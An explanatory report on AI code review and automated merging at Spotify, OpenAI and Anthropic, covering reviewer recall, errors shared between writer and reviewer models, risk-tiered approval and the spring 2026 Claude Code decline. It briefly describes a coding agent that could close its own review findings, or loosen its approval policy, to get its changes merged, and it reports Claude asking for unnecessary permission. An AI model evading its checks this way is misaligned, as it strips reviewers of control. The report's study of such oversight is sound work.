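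Spotify published these figures without a revert rate or a count of the faults that followed. The number of merged changes measures how much agent-written code was accepted, but it would also rise if reviewers became less careful.

Engineers now have 76% more pull requests to review, and the speakers at the March talk called review the new bottleneck. One of their remedies is to let the engineer who runs a migration approve its pull requests, while the owners of the code can still see them. That engineer knows the migration best but also wrote the prompt, and so is poorly placed to notice if the resulting code reflects a misunderstanding in it. Spotify is also considering automatic merging for documentation changes, where a mistake would usually do less harm. It is making its code more uniform so that agents and reviewers meet fewer special cases.

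Some users think reliability has already suffered. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes three Spotify outages between May and June 2026 that disrupted podcast publishing, and suspects that the company has put AI adoption ahead of reliability. The known causes do not establish a link to agents' code. In the May case, Spotify had added a new validation signal without properly connecting it to the step that publishes an episode. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer attributes the delays of 24 June to a scheduling bug, heavier processing for each episode, and a batch job that competed with new episodes.

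Singer, who heads technology at Spotify, reports one clear false pass from automated maintenance. In 2026, an automated upgrade of a dependency (a library that other code relies on) passed the checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether Honk or an ordinary script made the change, or what the checks missed.

Spotify responded by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the code. Stronger safeguards may catch the next upgrade that fails in the same way. The other two measures are more useful for failures that no check was written to catch, because someone who knows the component is at work when it breaks and can quickly undo the change.

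## OpenAI's code reviewer: a model that checks another model's changes

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same underlying model writes code and reviews it. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, whereas Spotify's judge compared the diff with the prompt without access to the rest of the codebase. OpenAI trained the reviewer to report only findings worth a person's time. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and every pull request inside the company.

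### What the reviewer can see and do

Most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but many bugs depend on code outside the diff. Suppose a function used to return an empty list when a customer had no claims, and a change makes it return nothing. The diff looks reasonable, but code in three other files loops over the result and will now crash. A reviewer with access to the repository can search for every place that calls the function. If it can also run code, it can run those calls for a customer without claims and see whether they crash.

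OpenAI had experienced engineers rate AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. These ratings are uncertain because engineers struggle to judge comments on code they do not maintain. Even a code change's author can misjudge a comment on it. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls dismissing a comment and discovering, after an hour's work, that Codex was right.

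### When a comment is worth posting

Every comment costs someone time, so OpenAI wants the reviewer to post the findings with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm adds the equivalent of another 30 minutes in needless edits and lost trust. The reviewer estimates a 60% chance that it has found a bug that would later take 10 hours to deal with. The comment's expected value in hours is 0.6 × 10 − 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.55, so the reviewer should post it. For a spelling mistake whose correction would save six minutes, the value is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 even if the mistake is certain, so the reviewer should not post a comment.

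With these figures, a bug that would waste one hour is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 50% sure of it. The threshold falls to 7% for a 10-hour bug and 0.4% for a 200-hour security flaw. The rule therefore favours reporting unlikely problems if they would do enough damage. But the reviewer has to guess the damage, and much of the harm from a data leak falls on customers, not on the developers whose time the rule is meant to save. Teams can adjust the balance for each part of their code in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions similar to CLAUDE.md.

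False alarms are also less of a problem when a coding agent deals with them. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed a check. In about 98% of cases, the work still passed its tests after the unnecessary repair. A team whose agents answer the review comments can therefore tolerate more false alarms than one whose engineers read them all.

### Precision and recall

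Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that identify real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that it reports. Suppose a week's pull requests contain 100 bugs. A cautious reviewer posts 50 comments, 40 of which identify real bugs, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A less cautious one posts 200 comments, 70 of which identify real bugs, so its precision is 35% and its recall is 70%.

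The second reviewer finds more bugs, but engineers may stop reading its comments if it raises two false alarms for every real bug. If they ignore a random half of its comments, they fix only 35 bugs, fewer than if they had acted on everything the cautious reviewer reported. OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall" for this reason, arguing that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is technically.

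The drawback for a safety control is that some of the suspected bugs the reviewer doesn't report are real. In the example, the reviewer that reports less lets through 60 bugs, and the one that reports more lets through 30. OpenAI accepts more false alarms in the automated checks it uses to train Codex, where no person has to read them. It keeps those checks separate from the reviewer it ships, partly because a model trained to satisfy its checker may produce code that is harder to review.

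### What OpenAI measured

The December 2025 figures are now a year old and describe earlier models. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

The share of comments that lead to a change is only a rough measure of precision, because an author may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. It does not measure recall, since a reviewer that found one bug in ten could have the same share.

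OpenAI measured recall in a separate experiment on how much computation a review needs. It took bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and had GPT-5.1-Codex look for them again with different computation budgets. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But recall was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank.

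This may be because Codex corrects the mistakes it easily notices before submitting its work, and the same model takes longer to find the rest. Whatever the cause, cutting spending on review may reduce protection most for code written by agents.

The test set contains only bugs that someone had already found, which makes the reviewer look better than it is. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs and the earlier reviewer found 50 of them. If the new reviewer finds 45 of those, it scores 90%. If it finds only 5 of the other 50, its true recall is 50%, but nobody can calculate that without knowing about those other bugs. Because an AI reviewer found all the bugs in the set, those that AI reviewers tend to overlook are the least likely to be in it. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the test also cannot show whether a report is right when a larger budget leads the reviewer to report something new.

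### When writer and reviewer overlook the same bug

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the second check also misses 20% of the bugs that got past the first, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second check instead misses 60% of the bugs that got past the first, together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Testing each check separately would not reveal this difference, because each still misses 20% of all bugs.

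A reviewer built on the same model as the writer may overlook the same problems that the writer missed in its own testing. Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, most of them will rarely fail at the same time.

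Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and every version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

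Of the 27 versions, 23 were each right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They did not think the specification was to blame. They also suggested that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, the bugs that survive a writer's tests are the ones a similar reviewer is most likely to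 miss.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the vendor or the language did not prevent these shared failures. Many programs should have calculated the smallest circle that encloses three points, but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

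A majority vote among three programs still helped, failing 131 times compared with an average of 387 for a single program. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173 each, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program.

Evidence from other tasks also suggests that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. Missing a bug differs from choosing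 a wrong answer, but these results give little reason to expect better models to solve the problem.

OpenAI argues that checking a change is easier than writing it, because the writer has to get the whole change right while the reviewer only has to find one way it fails. OpenAI expects both abilities to improve together, and watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues admit that they have no clean way to measure whether this is happening, so they compare how often the reviewer finds useful issues in pull requests by Codex and by people. They consider it similarly effective on both, and conclude that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened.

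This comparison is weak evidence, because a bug that writer and reviewer both overlook produces no comment. If the reviewer finds fewer issues in Codex's code, the code may be better, or the reviewer may be missing more of the same bugs that Codex missed. A more informative test would collect bugs found in other ways, such as through users' reports, and count how many the reviewer had missed in each kind of code. OpenAI says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but it gives no figures, and better coding models could have had the same effect.

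### Whether a different reviewer would do better

The simplest precaution is to start the review in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation in which they produced it. In one test, comments planted in the code had led models to write insecure patches. The models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the conversation presented the patches as the models' own earlier work. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The models tested are old, but the result supports Anthropic's practice of giving each reviewing agent its own context.

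Switching to a different model has less predictable effects. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 programming-contest problems and review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and wrote the final version itself.

| Writer | Solved alone | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Solved after review |
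|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second look. Claude fixed five more, but it was also better at these programming problems. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it did more harm than good. In this experiment, the reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence.

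A reviewer may also see a problem and decide not to block the change. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied a system that requires the writer and reviewer to come from different companies. Dong selected 110 short Python functions, written by a small Claude model, that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 11% of them after one reading. Over eight readings, it blocked 30% of them at least once, but also 16% of correct functions. A stronger Claude model blocked about 4% of the faulty functions and 3% of the correct ones.

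A blind spot shared by the Claude models does not seem to explain this result. When Dong counted every concern the reviewers raised, however minor, Claude had flagged 59% of the faulty functions and GPT-5.6 Terra 35%, even though Claude blocked fewer of them. Claude also raised concerns about more of the correct functions. In the review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, too, the three strict models all came from OpenAI, while all four Claude models were lenient.

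All the models in the first three groups that Dong tested missed the same 57 faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that the specifications for 44 of these did not settle what the hidden tests expected. Using a different model as the reviewer does not reliably catch violations of unwritten requirements.

Two different reviewers may still catch more errors than one reviewer used twice. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the writer's own model plus one by a different company's model found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the writer's model found 43%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin, so the result needs confirmation.

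### Giving the reviewer evidence it can check

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) examines when a weaker model can reliably review a stronger agent's work. In one case, Django should reject any value other than True or False. The agent's patch checks whether the value is in (True, False), but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. A reviewer who only reads the patch has to remember this quirk to catch the bug, but running the code with a 1 reveals it immediately.

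When Guo and colleagues gave reviewers organised but unverified notes about each patch, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When the reviewers also received the results of the project's official tests, GPT-4.1 and another model classified all 122 patches correctly. The same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The smallest reviewer still misread some results and rejected patches that had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that a program, rather than a model, act on a clear test result.

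In practice, a reviewer rarely has a decisive test for the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues also tried a system that a team could use. A model wrote a test for each issue, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the original code. The system used automatic checks where they could settle a case, and a small model reviewed the rest. It caught 76% of the faulty patches but rejected 66% of the good ones.

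Rejecting a patch that failed its generated test was right 82% of the time. Accepting a patch that passed was right only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% of all patches that were good. For a reviewer that can run code, a test that reproduces a bug is therefore strong evidence, but a passing test may be only weak evidence that the patch is good.

### How Codex compares with other reviewers

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that companies that publish benchmarks of AI reviewers consistently rank their own product first. Their own benchmark, *CodeReviewBench*, is more independent, although two of them work for companies whose tools it ranks. Every day it collects public pull requests that an AI reviewer has commented on. A language model then matches the reviewer's suggestions with the problems that developers later fixed. Precision is the share of suggestions that developers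 acted on, and recall is the share of the fixed problems that the reviewer had raised.

In spring 2026, Codex ranked fifth of 15 tools on precision, with 66.1%. It was outside the top five on recall, where the best tool scored 49.9%, and on a combined score that gives more weight to precision. Its absence from the combined top five implies a recall of no more than about 37%. Cubic had the highest precision, 75.5%, and a recall of 46.6%, so Codex's lower recall was not simply a result of its high precision.

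These recall figures also leave out any problem that both the developer and the reviewer missed. Zhang and colleagues' second test uses 136 issues that experts identified in 50 pull requests, but that list is incomplete too. It omits 41 concerns that were each raised by at least three tools. Six of the listed issues were not found by any of the 20 tools.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own simple reviewer with three different combinations of models. Each combination found a different 48 of the issues, so two of them together would have found more than either alone.

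### What a clean review is worth

OpenAI calls over-reliance "a serious risk" and warns teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz reports that some people have begun to assume code is safe to deploy once the reviewer approves it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug, and a reviewer with 40% recall flags 80 of them. Even if it raises no false alarms, 120 of the 920 pull requests with a clean review still contain a serious bug. A clean review therefore lowers the risk from 20% to 13%, which is useful, but if engineers read the code less carefully because of it, they could easily miss more bugs as a result than the reviewer catches.

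A review that finds no problems is least reassuring when the change is large. Zhang and colleagues found that a score combining precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than for those of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall dropped sharply. People also have the most reason to rely on the reviewer for large changes, because these take the longest to read.

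## Anthropic's Claude Code team: deciding by risk which changes need a person

The Claude Code team now lets some changes merge without human review if a classifier rates them low-risk and an AI review finds no problems. A year earlier, the team's head, Boris Cherny, said in NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) that an engineer should review every line of code.

Anthropic described the new process in a post on 15 October 2026, which the Japanese technology site @IT summarises in detail. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without a rise in reverts or incidents. Daily changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and the Claude Code repository is under similar pressure.

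Even without a risk-based rule, people probably would not have read every change carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. On pull requests without traceable AI use, the figure was 46%. If the number of comments reflects attention, people were already reading less closely, and a risk-based rule at least lets a team choose which changes get less attention.

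### One change through every layer

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to make the Claude Code desktop app reopen the user's last project when it starts. Claude writes the code, runs the tests, builds the app and compares a screenshot with the design. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh context, so Claude can fix obvious mistakes before the pull request is opened.

Opening the pull request starts CI, which runs linters and type checks, then builds and tests the code on every platform. Several agents also search the change for bugs in parallel, using the whole repository and the pull request's stated purpose. One of them might notice that the app crashes if the user has since deleted the project. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts it only if enough of them agree. Voting filters out false alarms, but it can also discard a report of a real bug that only one agent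 understood. A separate automated review looks for security flaws.

Once the change has the human approval its risk tier requires, it enters a merge queue, which applies it to the latest main codebase and reruns all the checks. This catches failures that arise only when pull requests that pass on their own are combined. For example, one pull request might rename a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. The queue tests the second with the first already applied, so the second fails the checks before it can merge.

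After the merge, new behaviour usually stays behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on for chosen users without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the "latest" release channel, and finally those on "stable". The author and an on-call engineer watch dashboards of reverts and incidents. If reopening projects causes problems, they can turn off the flag immediately, release a fix, or roll back to an earlier version.

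| Layer | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| Claude's own tests and the fresh-context review | Blocks nothing, but removes mistakes early |
| Required CI | Blocks the merge if a check fails |
| AI bug review and AI security review | Each blocks the merge until someone fixes every finding or closes it with a reason |
| Human approval | Blocks medium-risk and high-risk changes until one or two people approve |
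| Merge queue | Blocks the merge if the change fails on the latest codebase |
| Internal use and staged release | Can keep a merged fault from most users, if someone notices it |
| Monitoring and rollback | Shortens the time a fault lasts |

How well the AI reviews work as gates depends on who may close a finding. If the coding agent that wrote the change can itself give the reason for closing it, the agent can let its own change through.

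### What staged release and rollback can catch

Internal use and staged release give a few people a chance to notice unforeseen faults before most users encounter them. O'Reilly, reporting a conversation with Cat Wu of the Claude Code team, mentions an internal Slack channel where employees give feedback on the product.

But a small group of users reveals only frequent, visible faults. If 2,000 employees each start Claude Code ten times a day, a fault that affects one start in 100 will appear 200 times a day. A fault that affects one in 100,000 will appear about once every five days, and the person who sees it may take it for a fluke. Among a million customers with the same habits, it would appear 100 times a day. Employees' computers and projects also differ from customers', so some faults may not appear internally at all.

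Rolling back faulty code stops further crashes, but it can't bring back a deleted file or make a leaked password secret again. To prevent harms like these, a team has to rely on the checks that run before release.

### Which changes need a person

A classifier reads each change and assigns it to one of three tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
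| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The highest-risk code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

When a change's tier doesn't require another person's review, a second classifier decides whether the change needs one anyway. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's review.

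The tiers depend more on a change's likely consequences than on its size. A one-line edit to a system prompt, the model's standing instructions, needs human review because it can alter the agent's behaviour everywhere. A large new feature may not need human review while a flag keeps it switched off. The risk then arises when someone turns the flag on, possibly before any person has read the code.

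Mistakes in documentation can also do harm. Help Net Security describes a page about one of Anthropic's APIs that misled a customer about which usage data an administrator's key could retrieve. Claude opened a pull request to correct the page. The pull request passed the AI review, a documentation reviewer's check and the automated approval, and was merged that evening. These tiers class both the correction and the edit that introduced the mistake as low-risk.

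### What a misclassified change escapes

If the first classifier wrongly rates a medium-risk change as low and the second agrees, the change still goes through CI, both AI reviews and the merge queue, but without the approval it should have needed from one person. A high-risk change gets one human reviewer instead of two if it is rated medium, and none if it is rated low. It may also lack the flag, because an engineer is unlikely to put one around an edit that looks like a change of wording.

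Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes need human review, and the first classifier misses 10 of them. If the second classifier catches 80% of those 10, 2 changes merge without a person's approval. If it catches only 30%, because both classifiers make the same mistakes on the same diffs, 7 changes merge without approval.

That is a small number, and most of those changes would be harmless anyway. But the errors are unlikely to be random. A change is rated too low when its danger isn't apparent from the diff, and the AI reviewers are also more likely to miss that kind of danger.

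For example, a change might only reword an error message, so both classifiers rate it low risk. But Claude Code also reads the message, and the new wording makes it more likely to delete a file and start again. No test covers how the message affects the model, and neither review finds a bug because the code has none. An engineer who knows that part of the program might see the problem immediately.

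Rules that require a person to review changes to certain files avoid this weakness, since they apply regardless of what the change appears to do. However, someone has to list those files in advance, so the rules also depend on foresight.

*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a retrospective analysis in which Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of past production bugs. This is only a rough indication of how much AI review catches on its own, because those bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time, which made them harder to find than ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic's models have improved since. Still, AI review would probably miss a bug of this kind in a low-risk change more often than not.

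### What the falling revert rate shows

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in the Claude Code repository more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the new process did not cause many conspicuous failures, but much weaker evidence that it made changes safer.

The number of reverted changes can rise even as the share reverted falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

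The share can also fall because the mix of work changes. Suppose a team merges 1,000 ordinary changes in June and reverts 20. In September it merges another 1,000 ordinary changes and reverts 20, but it also merges 1,000 wording edits and reverts 2. Merges have doubled and the revert rate has fallen from 2% to 1.1%, a drop of 45%, although ordinary changes are as risky as before. A process that makes small changes easier to merge could well lead to more of them.

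No part of the team kept the old process for comparison, and the models that write and review the code were improving over the same months. A failed release in the spring may also have made the team more careful. Anthropic published its figures in mid-October, which left less time to find faults in September's changes.

The revert rate also captures only harm that someone noticed and dealt with by reverting the change. If an engineer turns off a feature flag or releases a fix instead, the faulty change stays merged and the revert rate doesn't rise. The team also tracks its incident rate, which should include some of these cases, but the published improvement is in reverts.

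Some problems never lead to a revert. In March 2026, a packaging mistake exposed Claude Code's source code, and Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* describes one function in it with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points. SlopCodeBench measures this kind of erosion, which presumably built up over many changes, none of them bad enough to undo. A comment elsewhere in the code recorded 1,279 sessions in which an operation had failed at least 50 times in a row, part of a bug that wasted about 250,000 calls to Anthropic's servers a day. A revert rate would not have revealed either problem. The leaked code is older than the process described in October, so it can't show whether that process works.

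The revert rate is more useful as a warning than as proof of safety, since a sudden rise would mean something had gone wrong even if nobody yet knew what. The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, a rule that would automatically require more approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

### A company that doubled its output

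*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

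Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and it did not rise when individual developers took up AI. Over the same period, the company handed much of its reviewing to machines:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
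| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

This is similar to Anthropic's result, and He and colleagues did more to rule out other explanations. For example, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the added pull requests were not trivial. But the study was designed to estimate AI's effect on output. It has no comparison group for the loss of human review, so it can't show what effect that loss had.

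Here too, the counts are less reassuring than the revert share. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised each developer's output 1.8-fold and the number of reverts 1.4-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, and the available records do not show whether they repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, which is weak evidence against a large rise in new faults. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the revert share.

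In *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel did compare changes that skipped human review with changes that received it. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that were reviewed. The 671 could include changes that Vercel's system wrongly rated low-risk, so the result also reflects some misclassification.

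However, the numbers are too small to settle the question. Zero reverts in 671 changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, while the reviewed group had a rate of 0.4%. Engineers could also request a review for any change, so the changes that worried them may have ended up in the reviewed group, which would make skipping review look safer than it is.

### More than 50 rounds in one night

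An AI reviewer and a coding agent can keep responding to each other for a long time. A pull request for Claude Code's command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, reports that the developer responsible eventually stopped the process. A person might have ignored the minor comments, but an agent acts on all of them, and each repair triggers another review.

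About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding a few more of the old bugs each time. In this case, one review found only some of the bugs the reviewer could find, so a clean result from a single review may be weaker evidence that code is free of bugs than it seems.

@IT reports that after the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed within one round rose from 65% to 78%. The share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, and the average number of reviews before a pass fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

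Fewer rounds are an improvement only if the reviewer still catches as many bugs, since a reviewer that left out its later findings would also finish sooner. So the team also tracks recall. It built a test set from pull requests that it had reverted or that had caused incidents, and engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug. The team runs the reviewer on this set every day. Like OpenAI's, the set contains only bugs that somebody noticed.

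### Code Review and Claude Ship

Anthropic released a version of the reviewer to customers in March 2026 as Code Review. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic introduces agent based code review for Claude Code*, the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The second figure probably understates false alarms, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

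Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives the example of an existing bug found in code that a pull request happened to touch. A person checking the new lines would have had little reason to examine that code.

Unlike the version the Claude Code team uses, the public version does not block merges by default. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that the check always finishes with a neutral result. A review that crashes or times out does not block a merge either, and the system skips reviews once a customer reaches its monthly spending limit. A team that wants to block changes has to write a CI step that reads the number of serious findings. That step should also block the merge when the result is missing.

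Reviews take 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25 each, so a company with 1,000 pull requests a day would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a day to review each one once. Some developers doubted that this was practical for busy projects. A team can save money by reviewing each pull request once instead of after every edit, but then later edits go unreviewed.

Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched on 23 November 2026, adds an agent that repairs failing checks and one that approves changes under a written policy. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that with GitHub's automatic merging turned on, a change can now go from pull request to main codebase without a person touching it. Because the policy is a file in the repository, a team should require a person's approval for any change to it. Otherwise an agent could loosen the policy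 in one pull request and rely on the looser version in the next.

Anthropic advises customers to start in an observe-only mode, in which the approving agent reports what it would have decided while people keep reviewing as before. Suppose the agent would have approved 500 changes in a month, and reviewers found serious bugs in 5 of them. At least 1% of its approvals would have been wrong, and the team can examine those five changes to see which kinds its policy should send to a person. Reviewers should not see the agent's verdict before giving their own, because they might then review less carefully and miss errors the trial is meant to count.

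## The Claude Code decline of spring 2026: an agent update that passed its evals

A faulty update to a coding agent can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, for every customer, whereas a faulty pull request usually affects one product. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three updates to Claude Code that lowered the quality of its work, and all three had passed the company's checks. According to Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the models were unchanged and the faults were in the harness, which includes the default settings, the code that manages each conversation and the system prompt.

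| Update | In effect | What it had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Internal evals, which showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Several human and AI code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and internal use |
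| Length limits on the agent's messages added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of internal testing, and a set of evals that showed no decline |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The evals showed that medium effort would reduce quality somewhat, but Anthropic decided the shorter waits were worth it. In early April Boris Cherny, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, still called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the change soon afterwards.

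The evals detected this decline, but the team misjudged how much quality users were willing to give up. An average score can also hide a large loss for some users. Suppose the agent does 90% of tasks as well as before, but its success rate on the hardest 10% falls from 50% to 35%. The overall score drops by only 1.5 points, but an engineer who uses the agent only for those hard tasks sees a drop of 15 points.

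The second update contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made earlier edits. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, so that resuming would take less computation. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of what it was doing and why, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug also made Anthropic's servers reprocess text they would otherwise have stored, which probably used up customers' usage allowances faster.

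In the third update, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but the limits also made it worse at programming.

### How Anthropic found the causes

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first tell them apart from normal variation in feedback. The updates reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither the company's evals nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. The idle-session bug was especially hard to find because a separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. They took more than a week to confirm its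 cause. Anthropic credits the users who reported problems or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

Some customers had data as evidence of a decline. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions. Laurenzo's team used a stop hook to catch Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The hook caught no such cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards.

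That timing fits the lower effort setting, but Laurenzo dated the wider decline to February, before any of the three updates. Cherny replied that a display change had left the model's reasoning out of stored transcripts, which had probably distorted part of the analysis. Cherny also said that since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set its own thinking length by default. The post-mortem does not cover that change, so its contribution to the decline is unknown.

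*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that Anthropic initially implied nothing was wrong. Users began complaining soon after the effort change, but Anthropic took about a month to reverse it.

Engineers investigated the system prompt by removing individual lines and running a broader set of evals than before. On one eval, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the limits.

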